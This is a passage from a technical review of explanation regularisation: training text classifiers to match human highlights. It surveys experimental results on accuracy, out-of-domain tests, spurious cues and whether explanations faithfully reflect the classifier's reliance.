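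| Guided attribution and penalty | Movies, accuracy | IMDb contrast sets passed | MNLI, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 73.9% | 46.2% |
| Input × gradient, absolute error | 95.5% | 81.5% | 52.4% |
| Input × gradient, order loss | 84.5% | 69.7% | 55.3% |
| Attention, absolute error | 96.2% | 81.3% | 50.3% |
| Learned extractor, cross-entropy | 74.7% | 29.3% | 40.9% |

The best combinations removed more than half of the errors on Movies, but results depended heavily on the method, and the best method for sentiment was not the best for inference. Order loss with input × gradient gave the highest score on MNLI but made BigBird worse on film reviews. The learned extractor did badly on all three tests. Joshi and colleagues suggest this was because they trained it to match highlights without the deletion losses that tie its choices to the classifier.

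On the contrast sets for inference, training BigBird with input × gradient and absolute error raised its accuracy on edited sentence pairs from 43.7% to 52.0%. The share of sets in which it labeled every pair correctly rose only from 16.8% to 17.5%, so it did not become much better at following a change in meaning.

Joshi and colleagues used functional tests, which are artificial sentences covering vocabulary, logic such as negation, names, and robustness to typing errors. Guiding input × gradient reduced the average failure rate with every penalty. Order loss reduced it most, although it did poorly on film reviews. Guiding attention gave mixed results, and the learned extractor increased failures.

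Stacey and colleagues measured smaller but more certain improvements with BERT. Their five out-of-domain tests were the "matched" and "mismatched" halves of MNLI's validation data, SNLI-hard, HANS and ANLI. SNLI-hard contains the e-SNLI test pairs that a model got wrong when it saw only the second sentence. In HANS, common shortcuts based on sentence structure give the wrong answer. People wrote ANLI to be difficult for models.

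| Test | BERT, labels only | BERT with guided attention |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI-hard | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| MNLI, matched | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 72.5% | 73.4% |
| HANS | 56.8% | 58.4% |
| ANLI | 31.8% | 31.4% |

The improvement on SNLI-hard was twice that on the full test set, which suggests that BERT came to rely less on the second sentence alone. The share of the marker's attention on the first sentence and the separator after it also rose, from 23% in the ordinary classifier to 51% when Stacey and colleagues guided all 12 sets of weights.

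Higher accuracy on texts like the training data doesn't guarantee higher accuracy on other texts. Stacey and colleagues rebuilt LIREx, a system of four models that generates an explanation for each possible label. Its accuracy was 1.02 points higher than BERT's on the e-SNLI test pairs but 0.85 points lower on MNLI, a different dataset.

The two research groups' results for inference differ in size partly because Joshi and colleagues' classifier, BigBird, had more room to improve. Trained without highlights, it scored only 76% on e-SNLI itself, while Stacey's BERT scored 90%. Joshi and colleagues also averaged over three training runs, and their results varied much more from run to run than Stacey's.

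### Other tasks and models

Most of these experiments cover one or two tasks and a single model, but Kamp and colleagues guided the last layer's attention in four small models on six datasets. Besides SST, HateXplain and e-SNLI, they used AURC-8, in which a classifier decides whether a sentence is an argument about a topic such as the minimum wage. They adapted the other two datasets from grammar and name recognition. In one task, for example, the classifier decides whether a sentence mentions a person, and the name is the highlight. Some datasets had several versions, for a total of 14 tasks.

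| Model | Tasks with a higher average F1 | Of these, consistent across runs |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 5 |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 3 |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 2 |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0 |

Highlights consistently improved the classifier in 10 of the 56 combinations of model and task, meaning that the whole 95% confidence interval for the change lay above zero. In another six, the whole interval lay below zero, so highlights made the classifier consistently worse. Each interval is based on only three training runs, and Kamp and colleagues advise caution in reading them.

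The most useful improvement was on AURC-8, where highlights raised BERT's F1 from 0.69 to about 0.79 on topics it had not seen in training. On familiar topics, its F1 rose only from 0.81 to 0.82. This fits the pattern in the earlier out-of-domain tests, but the other three models' average scores on new topics all fell. ModernBERT gained 22% on HateXplain, but even with highlights it scored lower than BERT did without them.

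It would help developers to know in advance which highlights are worth using, but sufficiency scores did not reliably predict this. If low scores indicate informative highlights, the datasets with the lowest scores should benefit most. For BERT, the correlation between score and benefit across the six datasets was −0.49. This is in the expected direction, but a correlation this strong would arise by chance about a third of the time. The other models showed weak correlations or none.

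The results for individual texts didn't support the idea either. On the tasks where highlights had helped most, they mainly improved predictions for texts with high sufficiency scores, except in ModernBERT.

Carton and colleagues had more success with a related measure, how often a classifier chooses the correct label from the highlight alone. From this they expected a large benefit on MultiRC, a small one on FEVER and an uncertain one on e-SNLI, and their results agreed. But they tested only one model on three datasets, so the measure may not predict as well elsewhere.

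### Fewer labeled texts

Highlights should help most when labels are scarce. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2022), Pruthi and colleagues asked how much a teacher's explanations help a student model learn. Stacey and colleagues report that this work covered sentiment analysis and question answering, with up to 1,200 training examples for one task and 2,500 for the other. Guiding attention was the most effective method, and explanations helped more when there were fewer examples.

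Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, tested whether such improvements come from the content of the highlights. They had reason to doubt it, because earlier researchers had improved classifiers without showing them which words people consider important. Some spread attention over all the words, and others steered it away from words that should have been informative.

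For each training text, they picked as many random words as humans had highlighted, avoiding the highlighted words where possible. They then guided the attention of BERT and DeBERTa towards these random words, using the same method as for the human highlights. If the human highlights themselves improve accuracy, training on random words should leave accuracy unchanged or reduce it.

The table gives BERT's macro-F1 on the Movies dataset, averaged over five penalties: squared error, absolute error, KL divergence, order loss, and the total attention on words outside the target.

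| Training reviews | Labels only | Human highlights | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| 200 | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 500 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| 1,472 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 |

With 200 or 500 reviews, random words improved the scores nearly as much as human highlights did. Out-of-domain results were similar. After training on 500 film reviews, BERT scored 0.53 on Yelp reviews with labels only, 0.76 with human highlights and 0.74 with random words, again averaged over the penalties. Human highlights had a clearer advantage over random words with 100 reviews, although none of the classifiers did well. A penalty that encourages even attention over all words did about as well as no penalty.

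The earlier experiments by Joshi et al. and Kamp et al. compared training with highlights to training without them, so we can't tell from their results how much of any improvement came from what people marked. The same applies to any study that reports a gain from guided attention without this kind of control.

Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that guiding attention adds noise to training, which makes it harder for the classifier to overfit, or memorize its training texts. To test this, they shuffled the labels so that a classifier could reduce its training loss only by memorizing. Ordinary BERT began memorizing after about 100 training steps and DeBERTa after about 70. The classifiers with guided attention did not, and their training-loss curves were very similar whether attention was guided toward human highlights or random words.

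The test shows that the penalty hinders memorizing, which would be most valuable when there are few training texts. It doesn't prove that this is why accuracy improved on real labels, and the training settings are another possible cause. The researchers searched separately for the best settings for each method, including the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the classifier. For BERT trained on 100 SST snippets, the selected rate was 0.0000001 with labels only and 400 times higher with one of the penalties. The labels-only classifier can hardly have changed during training, so its low score may be weak evidence for the value of guided attention.

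Overfitting would also explain why a similar control by Stacey and colleagues gave an apparently conflicting result. When they shuffled the attention targets within each sentence, BERT's accuracy fell to 89.50%, below the 89.77% it reached with no penalty. They trained on about 550,000 sentence pairs, which makes memorizing less likely, so misplaced attention could lower accuracy without the offsetting benefit of reducing overfitting. Their improvement of 0.40 points is therefore better evidence that the content of human explanations helps than many larger gains on small datasets.

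Guided attention helped in only some of the 2026 experiments. It brought no out-of-domain improvement for classifiers trained on HateXplain. When DeBERTa was trained on all 1,472 film reviews, guiding its attention lowered its score on a set of consumer product reviews from 0.64 to between 0.35 and 0.54. The comparison between human and random words is also less reliable for DeBERTa than for BERT. In DeBERTa's out-of-domain results for SST, almost every pair of rows is identical, including the standard deviations, which suggests a copying error.

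### A planted spurious cue

Human highlights did make a difference in a second experiment, where Herrewijnen and colleagues planted a spurious cue. They took 500 film reviews and changed the punctuation in 25%, 50% or 75% of them. They replaced every period and question mark with an exclamation point in the positive reviews, and every period and exclamation point with a question mark in the negative ones. A classifier could then label the altered reviews correctly from their punctuation alone.

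They tested each classifier on reviews with the same cue, on clean reviews with normal punctuation, and on reviews with the cue reversed, so that positive reviews were full of question marks. A classifier that relies entirely on punctuation would label every review in the first set correctly and every review in the last set incorrectly. The table gives macro-F1 on the clean reviews, then on the reviews with the cue reversed.

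| Classifier and attention target | Cue in 25% | Cue in 50% | Cue in 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, none | 0.89 / 0.07 | 0.83 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.00 |
| BERT, human highlights (squared error) | 0.90 / 0.27 | 0.86 / 0.07 | 0.83 / 0.01 |
| BERT, random words (squared error) | 0.86 / 0.09 | 0.80 / 0.00 | 0.57 / 0.00 |
| DeBERTa, none | 0.89 / 0.51 | 0.90 / 0.16 | 0.88 / 0.05 |
| DeBERTa, human highlights (absolute error) | 0.89 / 0.73 | 0.95 / 0.30 | 0.94 / 0.37 |
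| DeBERTa, random words (absolute error) | 0.94 / 0.52 | 0.94 / 0.21 | 0.93 / 0.20 |

When 75% of the training reviews contained the punctuation cue, ordinary BERT learned little else and scored 0.55 on clean reviews. Training with human highlights raised the score to 0.83, while training with random words left it almost unchanged at 0.57. The researchers had excluded exclamation points and question marks from the random words, so both methods directed attention away from the cue. Only the human highlights also directed it towards words that express an opinion, which seems to explain the larger improvement.

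BERT still failed when the cue was reversed, scoring 0.01. Training on highlights had taught it to classify a review by its words when the punctuation was normal, but when the words and punctuation disagreed, it nearly always followed the punctuation. Such training would therefore help if a spurious cue disappeared from new texts, but hardly at all if the cue started to indicate the opposite label.

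Results for BERT also depended on the penalty. On clean reviews, with the cue in 75% of the training set, human highlights scored 0.82 and random words 0.62 with KL divergence, compared with 0.78 and 0.43 with absolute error. With order loss, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.76 for human highlights and 0.77 for random words.

DeBERTa was less susceptible to the cue from the start and did well on clean reviews with either target. Human highlights had an advantage mainly when the cue was reversed. At 75%, DeBERTa scored 0.37 with human highlights, 0.20 with random words and 0.05 with neither. The 0.37 has a standard deviation of 0.24 over three training runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The published DeBERTa results for squared error are the same for human and random words, so they can't resolve this uncertainty.

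When half of the training reviews contained the cue, both models did better on reversed reviews as the weight on human highlights increased. Yet tuning for the best classification score on 500 unaltered reviews had led to a fairly low weight for BERT with squared error, about a third of the weight on the labels. This illustrates why Ross and colleagues warned in 2017 against choosing the weight by ordinary accuracy. A developer worried about spurious cues needs a validation set in which the cue is absent or reversed.

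Punctuation is also a convenient cue to plant, because annotators don't highlight most of it. Annotators of hate speech, by contrast, may highlight the name of the group under attack. If that name is a spurious cue, training on their highlights would increase the classifier's attention to it.

### Attributions that hardly move

Herrewijnen and colleagues also checked whether the trained classifiers appeared to use the highlighted words. They computed SHAP attributions for up to 100 test texts per dataset and measured how often a highlighted word scored higher than one that wasn't highlighted. Random scores would give 0.50. They applied the same measure to attention.

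Guiding attention changed the attention weights but not the agreement between SHAP and the highlights. For BERT trained on all the SST snippets with KL divergence, agreement with the highlights rose from 0.49 to 0.83 for attention but went from 0.64 to 0.61 for SHAP. SHAP attributions tended to resemble the human highlights more closely when a classifier was more accurate, whether or not its attention matched them.

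The researchers suggest that either the training changes the classifier's decisions only slightly or SHAP fails to detect the change. Results with the planted cue give some support to the second explanation. When 75% of reviews contained the cue, training with human highlights and squared error raised BERT's score on clean reviews by 0.28, so its decisions had clearly changed, but SHAP's agreement with the highlights rose only from 0.54 to 0.55. However, the agreement score measures only whether SHAP ranks highlighted words above the others. It could have stayed the same if BERT had shifted its reliance from punctuation to opinion words that nobody had highlighted.

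## Does the classifier come to rely on the highlighted words?

Explanation regularisation rests on the assumption that if a classifier's attributions look more like human highlights after training, the classifier relies more on the highlighted words. Researchers have often credited this greater reliance for better out-of-domain results. But Ferreira and colleagues point out that earlier analyses mostly checked only the guided attribution, the one the explanation loss trains to match the highlights. A closer match there is weak evidence of greater reliance. Ferreira and colleagues therefore also examined non-guided attributions, which should change too if the classifier depends more on the highlighted words.

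### How attention can change while the decision stays the same

In the earlier rollout example, the marker attended to the position of "hate", but the vector there also carried information about "movie". If "movie" happened to occur in many negative training reviews, a classifier could choose the label based on "movie" while its top-layer attention matched the highlight "hate" perfectly, and neither part of the loss would penalize this.

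A penalty on only one of BERT's 144 sets of attention weights is even easier to satisfy, because the other 11 sets in that layer, and all later layers, can still bring in information from any word.

Rollout closes off some of these routes. Ferreira and colleagues write the rollout weights at layer l as

aₗ = ρ(hₗ, hₗ₋₁; aₗ₋₁)

where h stands for the vectors at each layer. Because aₗ depends on the rollout weights one layer down, its gradient contains an extra term,

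(∂ρ/∂aₗ₋₁) × (∂aₗ₋₁/∂θ)

which repeats all the way to the first layer. Training therefore corrects the attention in every layer. Top-layer attention has no such term. It still affects the lower layers through their vectors, but only as far as this helps the last layer attend to the right positions.

### Guided and non-guided attributions compared

Ferreira and colleagues trained BigBird-RoBERTa on 6,920 film review snippets from SST. They guided top-layer attention, rollout or input × gradient, and trained each version 15 times from different random starting points.

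They then computed six attributions for every version, using the three guides and three methods that are too slow to use in training. The first slow method, ALTI, estimates how much each word contributes to the vectors that attention mixes, then combines the layers much as rollout does. The second, DecompX, splits each vector into one part per input word and carries the parts through the whole network, including components that ALTI leaves out. The third is a variant of DecompX that continues through the output layer to the label.

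The table shows agreement with human highlights as an AUC, the percentage of the time a highlighted word scores higher than an unhighlighted one. Random scores would give an AUC of 50.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX to the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Guided attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
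| Guided rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Guided input × gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |

Guiding attention more than doubled its agreement with the highlights, from 35.6 to 78.6. Agreement hardly changed for the other methods, except ALTI, where it rose by 5.5 points. ALTI includes the attention in the last layer, so its agreement would probably have risen somewhat even if nothing else in the network had changed. When the researchers measured attention layer by layer, they found that only the last layer's attention had come to resemble the highlights.

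A classifier could shift its reliance from one highlighted word to another without changing the AUC. Ferreira and colleagues checked for this by comparing the full word rankings of ordinary and guided classifiers. For non-guided attributions, the two rankings were about as similar as those of two ordinary classifiers with different starting points.

Guiding rollout or input × gradient toward the highlighted words barely improved even the guided attribution's agreement with them. The researchers had chosen the penalty's weight by classification loss, which favored settings that left the explanation loss high. For rollout, the explanation loss ended at 0.064, twice the lowest value they reached when training only for agreement with the highlights.

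### Forcing the match

In a second experiment, Ferreira and colleagues stopped trading the two losses against each other and set a limit instead:

minimize the classification loss, subject to explanation loss ≤ b

The search for a suitable limit b began with networks trained on the explanation loss alone, without the labels. When the guide was top-layer attention, these networks' attention agreed with the highlights better than that of any actual classifier, with an AUC of 89.0. Attention can therefore match human highlights closely even in a network that hasn't learned to classify.

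They set b, the limit on the explanation loss, close to the lowest loss from these trials. During training, the algorithm adjusted the penalty's weight to keep the explanation loss near b.

| Forced match | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input × gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX to the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 68.3 | 56.8 | 57.6 |
| Rollout | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 87.9 | 81.3 | 76.9 |
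| Input × gradient | 63.9 | 42.9 | 81.5 | 74.8 | 64.8 | 61.3 |

Forcing top-layer attention to match the human highlights still left the scores of most other explanation methods about the same. Forcing rollout to match them changed the scores of all the other methods, including DecompX, which rose from 57.5 to 81.3. This is good evidence that the classifier had come to rely more on the highlighted words. It also shows that the non-guided methods' scores can change when the classifier's reliance does, so their stability in the first experiment suggests that its reliance changed little there.

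The change made the classifier worse, however. The next table gives macro-F1 for SST and four out-of-domain tests.

| Training | SST | Movies | Yelp | IMDb | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 91.2 | 83.9 |
| Guided attention, ordinary penalty | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.1 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| Attention, forced | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 90.7 | 83.4 |
| Rollout, forced | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 89.2 | 81.4 |
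| Input × gradient, forced | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 80.0 |

The ordinary penalty on attention improved every out-of-domain score, but there was little sign that the classifier relied more on the highlighted words. Forcing rollout or input × gradient to match the highlights increased that reliance but lowered every score. The first classifier's improvement on new texts therefore probably didn't come from greater reliance on the highlighted words, as the method's supporters had assumed.

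Some of the benefit seems to come from avoiding bad training runs. Ferreira and colleagues note that a few ordinary classifiers did poorly on new texts, which happened less often with guided attention. On Movies, the standard deviation across runs fell from 4.4 to 2.4. This is consistent with what Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest, that guided attention makes it harder for a classifier to memorize the training texts, even when the target words are random.

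The losses in the last two rows may come from relying on the highlighted words, since SST's highlights come from a rule applied to phrase ratings and may leave out context that the classifier needs. Or the limit may make training harder. Forcing top-layer attention to match lowered scores by at most 0.6 points on any test, so a limit is not always harmful. But the Movies scores for input × gradient had a standard deviation of 15 points, which suggests that training went badly in some of those runs.

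Ferreira and colleagues also found that individual classifiers whose attributions matched human highlights more closely did not do better on out-of-domain tests, whether the researchers measured the match on SST or on the new texts. A developer therefore can't use plausibility to pick the classifier that will perform best on unfamiliar reviews.

These results come from one network and one task, sentiment analysis. The researchers think results on other tasks are unlikely to differ because the problem lies in the method, but they haven't tested this.

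### One set of attention weights in a hate speech classifier

Supervised Rational Attention, the method in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, is close to the case where the inference looks weakest. It guides a single set of attention weights in the ninth of BERT's 12 layers and presents those weights as the explanation of each prediction.

The researchers compared it on HateXplain with three other BERT classifiers. The first learned from labels only. The second used Mathew and colleagues' original attention guidance. The third, by Kim, Lee and Sohn, learned to fill in missing parts of human highlights before learning the labels.

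| BERT classifier, explained by attention | Overlap F1 | Area under precision-recall curve | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.130 | 0.778 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| Original HateXplain guidance | 0.120 | 0.626 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| Filling in highlights first | 0.141 | 0.745 | 0.479 | 0.067 |
| Supervised Rational Attention | 0.539 | 0.753 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

Training on explanations raised overlap F1 to about four times that of the classifier trained on labels only, while macro-F1 was almost the same (0.682 compared with 0.674). Comprehensiveness, the drop in the classifier's confidence when the words its attention picks out are deleted, was slightly lower. It should have risen if the classifier had come to depend much more on those words.

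Recurrent networks in the same comparison show a similar pattern. The original HateXplain guidance raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.643 to 0.841, but raised comprehensiveness only from 0.278 to 0.281. For BERT, the same guidance made the attention less like the human highlights on both measures, although it was meant to make them match.

Part of the large gain in overlap F1 may come from how the researchers turned attention into a set of words. On area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a cutoff, Supervised Rational Attention scored slightly below BERT trained only on labels. But the guidance did change the weights it targeted. Their overlap F1 was 0.019 without guidance and about 0.54 at the recommended penalty.

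The researchers describe the new explanations as more faithful and more human-like. They take the comprehensiveness score to mean that the classifier uses both the highlighted words and the wider context. Negative sufficiency means the classifier was more confident when it was given only the selected words, and the researchers suggest that the rest of the post had been distracting it. This is possible, but Kamp and colleagues found that sufficiency mostly reflects the effect of the surrounding words, so it is weak evidence of reliance on the selected ones. The published results also don't include comprehensiveness or sufficiency for the same set of weights without guidance, which would have been the most direct comparison.

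In one of their examples, a post uses a reclaimed slur in a friendly way, and the classifier correctly labels it normal. The guided weights put 99% of their attention on the two pieces of the slur. The classifier probably used the friendly context, while the guided weights marked the word that annotators usually mark in abusive posts. A reader who took the attention as the explanation would instead conclude that the classifier called the post normal because of the slur.

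The researchers also guided other layers and other sets of weights and got nearly the same agreement each time, with overlap F1 between 0.52 and 0.55. They take this as a sign that the method is robust. We would also expect this result if training can impose a human-like pattern almost anywhere in the network with little effect on the decision.

A second test used Brazilian Portuguese comments and BERTimbau. The guided attention matched human highlights best, with an overlap F1 of 0.716, compared with 0.660 for SHAP and 0.586 for LIME on an ordinary BERTimbau classifier. But deleting the words it chose affected the classifier's predictions least, with a comprehensiveness of 0.454, compared with 0.846 for SHAP and 0.909 for LIME. The comparison isn't exact, because the guided and ordinary classifiers were separate models, and the guided one's comprehensiveness varied considerably between runs.

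The fairness results are harder to attribute to the highlights. Each score in the next table measures how well the classifier separates toxic posts from normal ones, where 1 is perfect.

| Posts that mention an identity group | BERT from the HateXplain study | Same setup as the new method, no guidance | Supervised Rational Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both toxic and normal posts | 0.762 | 0.717 | 0.714 |
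| Only the normal posts (tests for false alarms) | 0.709 | 0.717 | 0.718 |
| Only the toxic posts (tests for missed abuse) | 0.757 | 0.817 | 0.835 |

The researchers say that training on highlights helped the classifier recognize abuse aimed at identity groups, though it did somewhat worse on the first measure. But most of the difference in each row was already there without guidance. Increasing the penalty to ten times the recommended strength also left all three scores close to the unguided ones. Differences in how the two studies trained and tested BERT seem a more likely cause of the gap.

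### What if the attributions are wrong?

A supporter of explanation regularisation could reply that the non-guided methods are imperfect too, and that their stability proves little if they miss a real change in reliance. This objection has some support, because different attribution methods often disagree about the same classifier. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, the rank correlation between attention and input × gradient was about 0.45, and LIME's correlations with the other methods were near zero or negative. LIME disagrees partly because it scores whole words while the others score pieces of words.

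SHAP attributions also barely changed in the planted-cue experiment, even though BERT's predictions clearly had. But non-guided attributions do sometimes change. When Talukdar and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict highlights, agreement rose slightly under both Integrated Gradients and SHAP.

Ferreira and colleagues anticipated the objection and tested their attributions by deletion on the ordinary classifier. ALTI and the two versions of DecompX performed best. These tests have weaknesses, but forced rollout shifted every attribution, which is a second reason to trust the methods. If attributions are nevertheless poor evidence of what a classifier uses, a more human-like guided attribution is poor evidence too, and the original inference loses its support.

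Instead of using attributions, researchers can change the input and see how the predictions change. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) did this with image classifiers. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added spurious cues, such as a colored square in the corner or a tint over the whole image. This let them show the classifier the clothing without the cue, or the cue without the clothing, and count how often it still gave the right label.

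Two penalties on the input gradient pushed attributions towards the outline of the clothing, and two other methods changed the training images. The most successful of these trained the classifier on images with everything but the clothing masked.

| Training | Largest average gain in attribution on the clothing | Largest average gain in accuracy with the cue randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties on attributions | 14 points | 1.6 points |
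| Changes to the training images | smaller and less consistent | 4.8 points |

The penalties mostly changed the explanations rather than the classifier's behavior, even though the researchers chose the penalty weight that gave the highest accuracy when the cue was random. Attributions from Integrated Gradients and another gradient method, both closely related to the attribution method used to guide training, improved most. Those from LIME, SHAP and a method that covers parts of the image improved less.

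Dembinsky and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimize for it. Agreement with human reasons may be a useful sign that a classifier behaves well, but a much weaker one if the classifier was trained to agree.

In their experiments, when the background predicted the label in 95% of training images, training on the clothing alone made the classifier rely more on the clothing, but deletion-style faithfulness scores fell for all six attribution methods. If a classifier relies on a corner patch, its explanations can still be very faithful as long as they point to the patch. Separate tests are therefore needed for whether a classifier uses the right evidence and whether its explanations identify the evidence it uses.

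The same balance may not hold for text. A cut-out shirt is still a complete shirt, but a highlight cut from a sentence may leave out a "not" and reverse the meaning. The closest equivalent for text, adding highlights as short training examples, made almost no difference to one of the two medical classifiers described earlier. The experiment's method applies to text more easily than its numbers do. Researchers can plant a cue, then check whether the classifier follows the cue or the real evidence when the two conflict.

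### What human judges can tell

Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, asked people to judge explanations directly. They trained two convolutional neural networks on the 1,800 highlighted film reviews. Both networks turned each sentence into a vector, gave it a weight, and classified the review from the weighted sum of the vectors. One learned its weights from human highlights and the other learned them from the labels alone. The network that learned from highlights was slightly more accurate on the 200 test reviews, at 90.0% compared with 88.5%.

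Workers on Mechanical Turk then saw two copies of a review and its predicted label. Each copy highlighted the three sentences with the largest weights in one of the networks. The workers chose the copy whose highlighted sentences better supported the label, or said the two were equal. The researchers discarded answers from anyone who failed a check question and required at least two workers to agree.

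Workers preferred the sentences selected by the network trained on highlights for 43% of reviews and those selected by the other network for 20%, and rated them equal for 36%. In one positive review, the network trained on highlights ranked "the performances are absolutely breathtaking" first, while the other network selected a sentence about a character in New York society. Workers also preferred the sentences from the network trained without highlights to three random sentences in 57% of comparisons, and preferred the random sentences in 16%.

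The workers saw only the text, the label and the highlighted sentences, so their preference shows that training on highlights made the explanations more convincing, but not that it made them more faithful.

The network's design is better evidence of reliance than the vote. Each sentence vector contains information from that sentence only, and the classifier multiplies the vector by the sentence's weight before adding it to the others. A sentence with a weight near zero can therefore contribute very little to the label. BERT mixes information between words before its last layer, so a low attention weight doesn't guarantee that a word contributed little. The weights in the 2019 network still don't show which words within a sentence mattered or how strongly each vector favored the label.

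The workers also saw only the 166 reviews that both networks had classified correctly. When Strout and colleagues looked at reviews that both had misclassified, the network trained on highlights tended to select sentences that supported the wrong label, while the other network selected more sentences that supported the right one. The researchers had too few cases to draw a firm conclusion, but they ask whether it is more useful for an explanation to give the best possible support for a decision or to give the reader cause to question it.

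### Is plausibility a proper goal?

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that developers shouldn't pursue plausibility for its own sake. People give explanations for several purposes, including to teach, to assign blame and to persuade. Someone who asks why a classifier made a decision wants to understand it and gains nothing from being persuaded that it was correct, but training a system to give plausible explanations teaches it to persuade. This matters most when the classifier is wrong, because a convincing explanation makes the error harder to notice. They compare this to the difference between an innocent mistake and a lie, and call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue.

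They illustrate the danger with an invented review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose a selector has learned to imitate human highlights and passes its chosen words to a predictor. In the training data, "Iran" is even more strongly associated with negative reviews than "disappointed" is. The selector classifies the review as negative because of "Iran", but people rarely highlight a country's name as the reason for disliking a film, so it passes "disappointed" to the predictor, which wrongly labels the review negative. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label, yet anyone reading the highlight would blame the error on "disappointed".

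A developer might still want plausible explanations because implausible ones can be useless, even when they are faithful in a narrow sense. A selector could signal its decision to the predictor through the positions of the words it picks, regardless of what they mean. Jacovi and Goldberg tested whether this was possible in three existing systems. Using only the positions of the selected words, a separate classifier predicted a system's decision on SST up to 62.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On news articles with four topics, it reached 42.4%, compared with 25% by chance. These results don't prove that the predictors used the positions, but nothing in their training prevented it.

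Jacovi and Goldberg don't think plausibility is the remedy. They want explanations to be faithful in the way that the reader expects. If readers take a highlight to be evidence for a decision, the system should guarantee that it is. Their proposal has three steps:

1. A classifier reads the full text and predicts a label.
2. A selector picks some of the words.
3. The classifier reads those words alone, and the system accepts the highlight only if the label stays the same.

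The selector can't influence the decision because the classifier has already made it, and accuracy doesn't suffer because the classifier reads the full text. But passing the check shows only that the accepted words are enough to produce the label. They may not be the words that produced it the first time, and many different selections could pass. In the review above, "disappointed" might pass even if "Iran" had determined the label.

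Their objection applies most directly to systems whose explanations are meant to convince. Explanation regularisation instead uses plausible attributions to make the classifier rely on better evidence. If that worked, the explanations would be both plausible and faithful, so they would not be deceptive. The objection therefore depends on whether training changes the evidence the classifier uses. Forced rollout arguably does change it, though it lowers macro-F1 by a few points. A classifier trained with a penalty on one layer, or on one set of attention weights, may give users human-like explanations for decisions that it still makes in much the same way as before.

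## Do explanations from a separately trained model match the classifier?

A separately trained explainer may have no access to the classifier's internals, whereas the attributions in explanation regularisation come from the classifier itself. Developers train the explainer to reproduce the reasons people gave for their labels, then give it a text with the classifier's label and present its output as the reason for the decision. This approach works with any classifier and doesn't affect its accuracy, but very little connects the explanation to the decision.

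### Two classifiers, one explanation

An explainer that writes sentences usually learns by minimizing

explanation loss = −log p(human explanation | text, label)

The loss is low when the explainer gives a high probability to the words the annotator wrote, and it doesn't depend on the classifier. During training, the explainer usually receives the label from the training data. It receives the classifier's predicted label only when it is in use.

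Suppose two classifiers label film reviews as positive or negative. Classifier A uses the review's sentiment. In classifier B's training data, the word "sequel" appeared mostly in negative reviews, so B labels every review containing that word negative and all others positive.

| Review | Classifier A | Classifier B | Explanation for "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tedious sequel with badly written jokes. | negative | negative | The reviewer finds the film tedious and the jokes badly written. |
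| A tedious film with badly written jokes. | negative | positive | The reviewer finds the film tedious and the jokes badly written. |

For the review with "sequel", the explainer receives the same text and label from both classifiers, so it has to give the same explanation for both, even though that explanation is true only of A. Replacing one word exposes the difference only because B's label changes, and the explainer then has to generate a justification for labeling a tedious film as good.

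The explainer receives only the label from the classifier. With two categories, the label carries at most one bit of information per text, which isn't enough to identify the words that mattered to the classifier in a long review. Training on more human explanations would help the explainer predict what a person would write, but it still couldn't distinguish between two classifiers that assign the same labels based on different words.

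A separately trained explainer may happen to give correct explanations, as it does for classifier A. But to know they are correct, a developer would first need evidence that A's decisions depend on sentiment, which the explainer can't provide. When the classifier makes a mistake, the explainer also has to generate an explanation for a label that no annotator justified for that text.

### Four ways to connect an explanation to a decision

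Researchers have tried to make explanations match the classifier more closely by changing the order of classification and explanation, combining both steps in one model, or giving the explainer access to the classifier's internal signals.

| Arrangement | Link to the decision | How the link can break |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, then explain | The explainer sees the predicted label. | The explanation suits the label but not the way the classifier reached it. |
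| Explain, then predict | A second model predicts the label from the explanation. | The explanation only passes on a label that the first model has already settled on. |
| One model for both | The label and explanation share an internal representation. | The two outputs depend on different parts of that representation. |
| Explainer reads internal signals | Different classifiers can produce different signals. | The explainer learns which signals predict human highlights, whether or not they affected the label. |

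Camburu and colleagues tried several of these designs on e-SNLI with recurrent networks. In one, a single network encoded both sentences, predicted a label and then generated an explanation that began with that label. Its accuracy was 83.96%, compared with 84.01% for the same network without explanations. In another, one network generated an explanation and a separate network predicted the label from that explanation alone, and accuracy fell to 81.71%.

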